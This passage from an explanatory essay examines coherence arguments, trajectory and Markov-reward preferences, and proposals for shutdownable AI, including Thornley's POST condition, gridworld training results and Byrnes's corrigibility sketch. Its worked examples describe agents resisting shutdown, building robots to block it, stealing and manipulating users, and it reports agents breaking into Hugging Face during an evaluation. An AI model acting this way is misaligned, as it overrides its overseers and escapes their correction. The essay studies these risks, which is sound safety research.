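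Shah replied that the quickest-prediction version would apply to too many things. He said that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, but that this gives them no reason to worry about the laptops taking over the world. Another commenter doubted that the test would be useful for a proposed AI, since anyone who had worked out the AI's behaviour in enough detail to apply the test could probably tell directly whether it would deceive people. Measuring program length makes the result depend less on who is predicting, but somebody still has to choose the programming language, and that choice can change the comparison by up to a fixed amount.

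### A theorem about final states

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a small theorem that shows how much follows if the limit is a strict one. In their model, each action has exactly one possible result. The policy's choice can depend on the current state and the time but not on anything earlier. Each final state has a value, and nothing that happens on the way has any. The proof goes as follows:

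1. Work backwards from the end. The value of a state is the highest value among the states reachable from it in one step: V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1).
2. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.
3. Suppose that two different states can each lead to A or to B, and the policy goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so they have equal value.
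4. An optimal policy that continues from A ends in a final state worth exactly as much as A, and the same is true of B. Those two final states must therefore be equally good.
5. These equalities can be chained together. If they connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, and in that case every other policy is optimal too.

Wentworth and Lorell also sketch a proof of the converse. If the equalities leave the final states in two or more separate groups, some assignment of unequal values makes the policy optimal.

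Their example is a policy that always stays in the same state when it could have moved to any other. Suppose the courier robot can move the parcel each day to the bay, the neighbour or the customer, but always leaves it where it is. If this behaviour fits a utility function over final places, the bay must be at least as good as the customer, because the robot leaves the parcel in the bay when it could take it to the customer. The customer must also be at least as good as the bay, because the robot leaves the parcel with the customer when it could take it back. The same reasoning applies to the neighbour, so all three places must be equally good.

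Someone who watched the robot once, with the parcel in the bay, couldn't have concluded this, because a robot that liked the bay best would have done the same. The proof also uses what the robot would have done if the parcel had been elsewhere. Knowing what it would have done does rule something out here, because the values attach only to final states.

The robot may be working as intended, since an engineer might want it never to move a parcel without permission. Wentworth and Lorell stress that their result depends on giving no value to earlier steps, because anyone free to choose rewards for those steps can make any policy optimal. They compare this to electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, they think coherence restricts an agent's behaviour when the agent is acting to achieve something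 far in the future.

The theorem holds even without a trader who offers a cycle of swaps, which answers people who say that nobody will ever try to money-pump them. It also extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. But the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, so it doesn't cover a courier robot that relies on an unreliable sensor.

The result also depends on how much detail the states include. If every state includes a complete log of the past, no two states can lead to the same next state, so there are no equalities and the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

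### Thornley's objection

Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and refers readers to professional theorems for the proofs. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite and concluded that none of them shows that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility.

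The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to expected utility, but neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thought the real argument was the complete class theorem, though he admitted he couldn't reduce it to a simple demonstration. That theorem is about dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

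Thornley thinks nobody has justified the completeness axiom. Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still can't decide, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

It may seem possible to exploit her. Suppose someone lets her either take the egg and a dollar now or choose later between the egg alone and the album. She doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so she may wait. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she may then take the egg, ending up without the dollar she could have had.

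Nothing in her preferences forces her to do this, however. Thornley suggests that she follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having refused the egg and dollar, she would take the album. He argues that an agent which follows this rule is safe from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. It also never has to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. (Preferential gaps are also the basis of Thornley's proposal for AI that doesn't resist being shut down.)

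Under this rule, the woman's choice between the egg and the album depends on what she turned down earlier, even if she cares only about what she ends up with. An agent with preferences only over outcomes may therefore need to remember its trajectory. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't allow for this unless the state includes what she turned down. They would answer that an agent with some other kind of preference usually still has revealed preferences, and that coherence arguments apply to those.

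Thornley acknowledges that Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022. But Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can resist those too. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson aims to show that rational agents ought to obey the axioms, which is different from predicting that advanced AI will obey them.

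### Pressure to become coherent

Even if no theorem guarantees that an AI will be coherent, the disadvantages of incoherence might still make coherence likely. Grace argues that Shah's reasoning concerns what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI need to know what is probable. She also thinks an agent isn't coherent just because an onlooker can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence depends on the agent's internal preferences and beliefs.

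Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function favours this sequence. But if the program's actual goals are for its user to have money and a good gym membership, and it weighs the two differently in each comparison, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

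To show that such inner conflict can be real even when the behaviour looks the same, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive away once its couple settles the argument.

Grace expects agents that resolve conflicts between their preferences to stay much the same but become less wasteful. An agent that will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives, each of whom undoes the others' work. If resolving the conflicts removes that waste, the agent will pursue whatever it wants more effectively and will probably look more goal-directed.

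She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also thinks the argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, and she isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

The pressure Grace describes starts from whatever the agent already cares about, so it needn't lead to preferences over outcomes. A courier robot that cared about keeping promises, but inconsistently, would presumably come to keep them more reliably. We would need a separate reason to expect it to start caring only about where the parcel was at midnight on Friday.

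People may also change a coherent agent that doesn't suit them. In another of Grace's examples, an AI is willing to pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays, although its owner wouldn't pay $13 on any day. The AI has no internal conflict, but it and its owner could do better together, so the owner has a reason to change it.

### Training on results

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a comment under Shah's post. He argued that Shah's objection had missed the point because training shapes an AI's preferences. If an AI is graded on later results during training, strategies that go round in circles will score worse, and a preference strong enough to make circular histories worthwhile wouldn't survive. He thinks evolution has had a similar effect on animals, which mostly behave as if they rank the things they want.

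Yudkowsky also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had reported in August that agents broke into the company in July, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to succeed.

Byrnes replied that the full argument needs both a reason to believe that "outcomes are what matters to the agent" and the claim that a highly capable agent which cares about outcomes will behave dangerously, for example by gathering power. The second part doesn't apply to every desire. If an agent wanted to avoid all planning and act at random, being very good at satisfying this desire would only make it act at random.

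Byrnes accepts that training can supply the missing reason. Developers already train AI systems on results, especially where a program can check the answer. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thinks that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume this without argument, and that without a proof, it may still be possible to build AI that also has other preferences.

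Another commenter accepted Shah's reasoning but thought his title, which denied that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour, had misled many people. Byrnes defended the title. He wrote that one could define "coherent" as effective at bringing about future outcomes, but that deriving goal-directed behaviour from that definition would be partly circular.

Byrnes seems right about the structure of the argument, and Yudkowsky's reason is convincing for preferences that lower an AI's grade. If training graded the courier robot on who had the parcel on Friday night, trying the customer first would again average 0.88 and always ringing the neighbour's bell would average 0.7, so training would favour trying the customer first. But a robot that waves at everyone it passes would get the same grade as one that doesn't, unless waving made it late, so training on results wouldn't select against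 preferences like this.

A grader can also assess the trajectory, as METR does when it counts cheating as failure. What training encourages therefore depends on what the grader assesses, which somebody has to decide.

### When "off" is one state or three sequences

One could ask what most coherent agents would do without knowing how developers will train an AI. The AI researcher Alex Turner has studied this by assigning preferences at random. The answer depends on whether the preferences are over outcomes or trajectories, and a small example shows why.

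Suppose a robot first chooses "off" or "on", then takes one of three further actions. The three actions all lead to the same final state after "off", but to three other final states after "on". If every final state receives an independent random utility from the same continuous range, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are reached by choosing "on", so "on" is the better choice with probability 3/4.

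Now suppose that we assign the random utilities to sequences of actions. Of the 2 × 3 = 6 sequences, three begin with "off" and three with "on", so the best sequence begins with "on" with probability 1/2.

| What receives a random utility | Number beginning with "off" | Number beginning with "on" | Probability that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Sequences of actions | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

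With 99 further actions instead of three, the first probability rises to 99/100 and the second remains 1/2.

The probabilities differ because the three "off" sequences end in the same outcome, and only a utility function over sequences can assign them different utilities. An engineer might object that a robot can't act after switching itself off. Its history would then end at "off", leaving four sequences and a probability of 3/4 in both cases. The result for trajectories therefore depends on what the engineer counts as an action.

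Turner's theorems extend the calculation for final states to larger environments. If an agent gives enough weight to the distant future and its rewards are random, its best policy tends to lead towards whichever part of the future gives access to more final states. He has also shown that most preference orderings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms share this tendency in the environments his theorems cover. An agent's coherence is therefore some evidence that it will try to stay on and keep its options open, but it isn't proof, because Turner also describes coherent preferences that don't have the tendency.

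Engineers don't choose utilities at random. If they give "off" the highest utility, the robot will switch itself off, no matter how many final states it could have reached by staying on. Turner accepts that the reward functions people write don't come from his random distribution, but he thinks we can still learn a good deal about the underlying incentives from the results. His theorems are also consistent with Shah's twitching robot, which maximises a utility function that a random draw would be very unlikely to produce.

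## Trajectory preferences that rule something out

Every robot, including Shah's twitching robot, maximises some utility function over trajectories. To rule out even one behaviour, an engineer has to limit what the function may depend on. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the usual limit is that a trajectory's value must be a sum of separate rewards for its steps. Thornley has proposed removing every preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that a machine has no reason to delay its own shutdown. Byrnes has sketched a looser limit, in which a machine compares its plans with concepts it has learned, such as "the humans will remain in control".

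### A reward for each step

A *Markov reward* is a number assigned to each step that depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

Markov rewards save an engineer a lot of work. Suppose the courier robot's reward depends only on its latest sensor reading and the bell it rings. Ringing with a full bay earns 0.6 at the customer's door and 0.7 at the neighbour's, and ringing with an empty bay earns nothing. The sensible plan from earlier, which tries the customer before the neighbour, is then optimal. The engineer needs only four numbers instead of 16, and the same four would cover a ten-day errand, which has over a million histories.

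*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can convey to a learning agent that does whatever earns the most reward. This is true whether tasks are defined as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to act differently in the two states. In the courier example, the states could be Thursday and Friday, and the shop could want the robot to ring a different bell each day. Let c₁ and n₁ be the rewards for ringing the customer's and the neighbour's bell on Thursday, and c₂ and n₂ the corresponding rewards on Friday.

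| Thursday, Friday | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| customer, neighbour | yes | c₁ + n₂ |
| neighbour, customer | yes | n₁ + c₂ |
| customer, customer | no | c₁ + c₂ |
| neighbour, neighbour | no | n₁ + n₂ |

Suppose both acceptable plans are optimal, and each earns the highest possible total, M. Together they include each of the four rewards once, so the four rewards add up to 2M. The two unacceptable plans together also include each reward once, so their totals add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any choice of rewards that makes both acceptable plans optimal therefore makes the unacceptable plans optimal too.

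Giving Friday's rewards less weight doesn't help, because it changes c₂ and n₂ in the same proportion. For the same reason, yearly values failed to express the author's wish for a reader in both years. In Abel and colleagues' other example, a robot on a grid may move left, right, up or down, as long as it always moves in the same direction.

No Markov reward can express that either order is fine and everything else is worse. The engineer can still make one of the acceptable plans the only optimal one, for example by setting c₁ and n₂ to 1 and the other two rewards to 0.

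Whether a Markov reward can express a preference also depends on whether all the acceptable plans have to be equally good. Suppose the shop has promised every customer at least one attempt, so the only unacceptable plan is to ring the neighbour's bell on both days. No Markov reward makes the other three plans optimal without making that one optimal too. If the engineer only needs every acceptable plan to beat every unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for each ring of the customer's bell is enough, because the acceptable plans total 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one totals 0. But the robot will then ring the customer's bell on both days, which leaves the parcel in the bay 16% of the time.

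Abel and colleagues also generated sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though this trend may not hold in other environments.

A computer can check efficiently whether a task has a suitable reward in a known environment, and can find the reward if there is one. But Alice has to know where Bob will be working, because a task may have a suitable reward on each of two streets without having a single reward that works on both. The courier's 0.6 may not work on another street, because it includes an estimate of how often one particular customer is at home.

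The usual remedy is to put more of the past into the state, as with the author's chain of readers. If Friday's state records which bell the robot rang on Thursday, the shop can have its rule against ringing the same bell twice, but somebody again has to decide what is worth recording.

### The axiom behind the sum

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which a ranking of histories reduces to Markov rewards. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to produce rewards of some kind. The reward for a step t after a history h can simply be the change in utility that the step makes:

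r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the utility of an empty history is 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so they rule nothing out. Each reward also depends on everything that has happened so far, which may be more than the robot or its owner can remember.

For Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. They state it in terms of lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B:

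u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The extra step multiplies the difference between the two histories by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. If γ(t) is 1, an agent that faces A and B with equal probability doesn't care which of them the extra step will delay. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over histories satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

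u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Because γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can never reverse the ranking of what comes after it. The rule against ringing the same bell twice needs such a reversal, because if the robot rang the customer's bell on Thursday, the neighbour's is better on Friday, and vice versa. The fifth axiom excludes every goal in which the past changes which future is better.

It doesn't exclude silly goals. If Friday counts for anything and the robot isn't indifferent between the bells, the robot will choose Friday's bell based on Friday's reading alone. Only 16 of the errand's 1,024 policies do this, since there are four ways to respond to Thursday's reading and four to Friday's. One of the 16 is the policy of the faulty robot with the stuck wire, which is optimal if each ring of the neighbour's bell earns 1 and nothing else earns anything.

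Some reasonable goals don't satisfy the axioms. Suppose the shop wants as many deliveries as possible, as long as the robot drops no more than half a parcel a day on average. Under a careful plan, the robot averages 5 deliveries and half a dropped parcel a day. Under a fast plan, it averages 10 deliveries and one dropped parcel, so only the careful plan is acceptable. Now suppose that, under either plan, the robot has an even chance of spending the day idle in the shop. The averages fall to 2.5 deliveries and a quarter of a dropped parcel for the careful plan, and 5 deliveries and half a dropped parcel for the fast one. Both plans are now acceptable, and the fast one is better. Adding the same chance of an idle day to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that goals with constraints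 can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot receives a tip of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a job that pays 0 and a job that pays 1. Its owner scores its behaviour by average income minus four times the variance. If the robot always takes the paying job, its income is 1 or 2, which has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If it takes the paying job only when it received no tip, its income is always 1 and the score is 1. The better choice depends on the tip, so no Markov reward can produce this behaviour unless the state records the tip. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies risk-sensitive tasks like this one, tasks with several objectives, and *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

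Bowling and colleagues also allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and calculates the reward from those observations. For example, the shop could base the robot's reward on a camera at the customer's door. This makes more goals possible, but the engineer must again decide which observations show that a delivery happened.

### Preferences that ignore a trajectory's length

A Markov reward can easily give a robot a reason to avoid being off, because a robot that stays on can collect more reward. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a limit that targets this problem directly. A trajectory's length, as he defines it, is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. His condition is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, and it has two clauses:

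1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley uses "preference" only to describe behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

POST requires preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, like the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If the agent were indifferent between lengths, any improvement to a long trajectory would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Adding enough money to the egg would probably make someone prefer it to the album, but no improvement or deterioration, however large, would make an agent that satisfies POST prefer a trajectory of one length to one of another.

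No utility function that gives each trajectory a fixed number can represent such an agent, because one short trajectory would need the same utility as each of two long ones whose utilities differ. Shah's construction still fits the agent's behaviour, but only because a history can include which options were on offer, as Herb's list of shares did.

Thornley uses an example with two possible trajectory lengths. An AI cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. The AI would lose one paperclip by resisting, but resisting would make the longer trajectory much more likely.

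| | Paperclips if it lasts one step | Paperclips if it lasts two steps | Probability of one step, two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. An AI that satisfies POST has no preference between running for one step and running for two, so it has no reason to give up a paperclip for the extra time. At each length, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown.

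POST concerns trajectories, but in practice an agent chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every trajectory length some probability whatever it does, because an agent that gave a length no probability could never learn that it was wrong. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same lengths, so he expects the agent to allow shutdown every time, instead of choosing at random as it would between a trajectory that certainly lasts one step and one that certainly lasts two.

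Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. For example, if an ice cream shop lets customers spin a wheel to decide their flavour, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the owner to tilt the wheel. Applied to lengths, this assumption gives a condition he calls *Neutrality*. If one option is at least as good as another at every length and better at some length, the agent chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each length.

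### Adding up across lengths

Neutrality doesn't determine whether to choose an option that is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose an agent earns money for its user. "Exploit" earns $1 in the first step and nothing in the second, while "invest" earns nothing in the first step and $3 in the second.

| | Total if it lasts one step | Total if it lasts two steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
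| Exploit | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 | $3 |

A useful agent should be able to invest when it will probably last two steps. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*.

He assumes that the agent's preferences over trajectories of any given length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each length has its own utility function. To put these functions on one scale, the engineer trains the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a short trajectory that earns $1 and a long one that earns nothing. The second gives an even chance of a short trajectory that earns nothing and a long one that earns $1. After this training, an extra dollar counts the same at either length.

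The rest of the derivation starts from "invest", which is worth 0 if the agent lasts one step and 3 if it lasts two, written (0, 3). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.5). It is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1, 1.5), because moving a dollar from one length to the other makes no difference to it. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1, 1.5) to (1, 1), which is "exploit". If its preferences are transitive, it therefore prefers investing to exploiting.

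The general proof repeats such transfers as often as necessary, using transitivity and a weak form of independence. Its conclusion is that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

The sums run over every possible length l, and uₗ(Xₗ) is the expected utility of option X if the trajectory has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

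An agent like this behaves as people might if they were certain they couldn't affect when they would die. Such people would still save money, but wouldn't pay for a safer car. The agent doesn't have to believe anything false, because it can know that its actions affect the length of its trajectory and not care about that.

The engineer has to decide how much weight to give each trajectory length. If a dollar in a one-step trajectory counts half as much as a dollar in a two-step one, the agent acts as if the one-step length were half as likely. The agent will invest too much or too little if these weights are far from the real probabilities, and POST gives no way of choosing the weights.

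The agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, working earns $1 and leaves a 99% chance of staying on to earn $100 more, while stealing earns $2 and leaves only a 1% chance. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether it is shut down early or stays on. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but somebody has to notice the theft and decide what else the agent should care about.

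#### When resisting doesn't cost anything

The argument works only if resisting shutdown would set back the agent's goals at every trajectory length. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue those goals. But an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the best place for a factory. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

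An agent might also think that if it resists shutdown and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 under Neutrality+, against 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, an agent that barely resists expects to make 11 paperclips if it survives, so it prefers barely resisting to resisting hard. Barely resisting raises its chance of lasting two steps only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The agent in this example therefore still prefers to resist, but its resistance has almost no effect.

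A similar problem arises when the agent can prepare for news it hasn't received. Suppose its final step is equally likely to earn $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut the agent down before it earns the $3. The agent could build a second robot in advance that blocks shutdown only if there is money to earn. By Thornley's figures, this raises the average value of the longer trajectories from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves the shorter ones at 2, so the agent builds the robot. He expects this to be rare in practice because such arrangements also use up resources, but in this example the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the second robot.

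### Coins and a delay button

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can produce POST in very simple agents. Each agent moves around a small grid that contains walls and coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square with a delay button, which adds four more. The agent can collect a coin worth at most 2 in four steps, but with the extra time it can reach the one worth 3.

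An ordinary reward for collecting coins teaches the agent to press the button. Thornley and colleagues instead reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. They grouped the runs into series of 64 and set the reward for a coin of value c at

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the current run's position in the series, N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of possible lengths. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run earn the same reward before earlier choices are taken into account. Suppose the agent is on its third run and chose the long length both times before. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the short length multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

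The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses a length at random and then collects as much as possible.

They measured *usefulness* as the average fraction of the available coins that an agent collected for the length it chose. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability:

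neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

The table gives the averages for ten agents of each kind after 131,072 runs.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and a neutrality of 0.9945 corresponds to choosing the two lengths about 54% and 46% of the time. The agents trained for neutrality collected slightly less of what was available, but they learned about as quickly as the others.

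In a realistic task, nobody would know the divisor m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore left it out in a further experiment, with one coin worth 1 and another whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. However, a neutrality of 0.5 allows an agent to choose one length about 89% of the time. They argue that even a biased choice is enough, because an agent willing to choose at random has no reason to give anything up for a different bias.

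*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since used the same kind of reward to train neural network agents. These agents also came close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality in gridworlds.

None of these agents faced a choice about whether to resist a person. An agent gives up nothing by pressing the delay button, and the button always works, so the grid tests only whether the agent has a preference between trajectory lengths. It doesn't test whether the agent would give something up for a better chance of a longer trajectory, which depends on Thornley's assumption about costly shifts. Thornley and colleagues call their argument for that step somewhat speculative and plan to test it with buttons that work only some of the time.

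### What counts as shutdown?

In the gridworld, shutdown is the end of a run, but a courier robot can stop working because somebody presses its off-switch, its battery runs flat or a car hits it. If all of these ended the trajectory, a robot that satisfied POST would not give up anything to avoid being run over.

Thornley therefore suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal that tells the agent to shut itself down. A collision then doesn't change the trajectory's length, so the robot can care about avoiding one. In his example, a robot that collects rubbish knows that the signal will arrive at the fifth step. If it crosses the road at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 in each of the first four steps and a 50% chance of earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns nothing in the first step but 3 in total, so it waits. "The signal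 never arrives" also counts as a length.

This definition would do well on the clarity test. A clairvoyant could easily say at which step the robot received a certain signal, but would have many questions about what "resisting shutdown" means. Thornley points out that an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying its user isn't, and that the difference depends on what people want. He thinks POST is easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, partly because the definition of POST doesn't include resistance.

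But people don't always shut things down by sending the official signal. Suppose the courier's off-switch is out of radio range and the shop's owner runs after the robot to pull out its battery. The definition treats losing the battery as an accident, like being hit by a car, so the robot may go out of its way to avoid it and could reasonably drive away. The engineer could count a removed battery as a signal too, but then the robot would be neutral about a thief removing it as well as the owner. To distinguish the owner from the thief, the definition would have to say who is entitled to stop the robot, which brings back some of the questions about people's wishes that the signal was supposed to avoid.

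The engineer also has to decide how to measure the length if the robot sleeps overnight, receives a software update or makes a copy of itself. Thornley sees copies as a risk to his proposal, because an agent might build others to do its work, and those might resist shutdown. He expects exact copies to inherit the original's neutrality. He thinks capable agents without it would be harder to make, and that people would more easily notice an agent making them.

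These decisions are few compared with the ones that clause 1 leaves open. POST requires some ranking of same-length trajectories but doesn't specify which. Thornley considers this an advantage because he wants people to be able to shut down a machine even if it has learned the wrong goals. He excludes only rankings that value resistance for its own sake. An engineer who also wants the machine to deliver parcels still has to define what counts as a delivery.

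### Scoring plans against learned concepts

Byrnes would let a machine use vague concepts instead of replacing them with signals or sums. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he sketches an AI that scores each plan on how well it matches two concepts. One is a result, such as "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe". The other is "the humans will remain in control", which isn't a fact about any one moment. The AI then chooses a plan with a high combined score.

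Byrnes's model is how people think about "going to the football game". The idea includes what someone does now and later, what they expect to happen at the game and afterwards, and a good deal of background about football. People can tell that a plan fits this idea without defining when the activity starts or which moments count. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be able to recognise such extended patterns too, and thinks developers might be able to make an AI want its plans to match one.

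A preference for plans that keep humans in control rules out whatever the AI's concept of human control rules out. Nobody has to write a definition, but judgement is still involved in the examples from which the AI learned the concept and in how it extends them to new cases. The concept also has borderline cases. Giving a borderline plan a score of 0.6 doesn't settle whether it keeps humans in control, and the engineer may have no way to check why the AI chose 0.6 instead of 0.4.

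Someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the courier's owner calls while the robot is on its way. Ignoring the call scores 0.95 for "the parcel will reach the customer" and 0.3 for "the shop will remain in charge". Answering it, which may mean turning back, scores 0.7 and 0.9. With a weighted average, the robot ignores the call if delivery has more than about 71% of the weight. If the engineer instead rejects any plan that scores below 0.5 for control, the robot always answers, but it has no reason to prefer a plan that scores 0.9 for control to one that scores 0.51.

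One of Byrnes's commenters objected that the proposal was far too abstract to assess. If "the humans will remain in control" is a coherent idea, the commenter argued, it should be possible to write down the utility function for a toy environment. The commenter saw a serious problem if the idea isn't coherent, because the part of the AI that cares about results might exploit inconsistencies in the part that cares about control until only results mattered. The commenter also thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had probably tried something very similar in more detail and found that it didn't work.

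Earlier formal work supports part of this objection. Byrnes had suggested that researchers found corrigibility difficult because they considered only preferences about future states. The commenter who pointed out that MIRI's corrigibility paper uses complete histories also cited a paper on *utility indifference*, which defines its reward function on histories, and a paper on interrupting learning agents, which specifies a reward at every step. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't read the paper on utility indifference, but he still saw the assumption that preferences concern only future states in MIRI's less formal discussions.

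Researchers working on utility indifference could already use preferences over whole histories, but they lacked one that solved the shutdown problem. Utility indifference adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as staying on. According to Thornley and colleagues, this leads the agent to act as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off-switch working.

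Byrnes replied that MIRI had been trying to formalise things, and that nobody knows how to formalise the fuzzy concepts he means. He couldn't offer a mathematical theory that includes "going to the football game", and said he wouldn't publish one even if he had one, because he thinks the information might be dangerous. But human brains use such concepts, so he considers it obvious that a machine could too.

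He also said that the commenter had mistaken the purpose of his post, which was to answer people who think this line of research can't succeed. He compared this to rebutting an argument that a certain strategy could never prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Someone can show that the argument fails without knowing how to carry out the strategy. This is a fair defence of the post, but it doesn't answer the commenter's main complaint, since an engineer can't test a research direction for unsafe plans.

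The two also disagreed about what a more capable AI would do with such a concept. Byrnes argued that the AI wouldn't rewrite itself to stop caring about human control, because a plan to do so would score very badly for "the humans will remain in control". The commenter thought this naive, because a powerful enough search might find plans that fit the AI's concept closely and still look bizarre to people. The commenter added that an AI trying to improve a rough concept of control would have to think about how the new version might fail, and doing so could undermine the old one. Byrnes answered that an agent looks for such plans only if it wants to, and that the properties of the whole agent matter, not just how well one concept survives optimisation.

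That answer depends on how the machine searches. If it considers a few plans that resemble ones people have made, it will mostly apply its concept of control to familiar cases, but if it searches through millions for the highest score, it is more likely to find a plan to which it misapplies that concept. Byrnes described the proposal as a research direction, not a concrete plan, and said he had become somewhat more sceptical of it over the previous two years.
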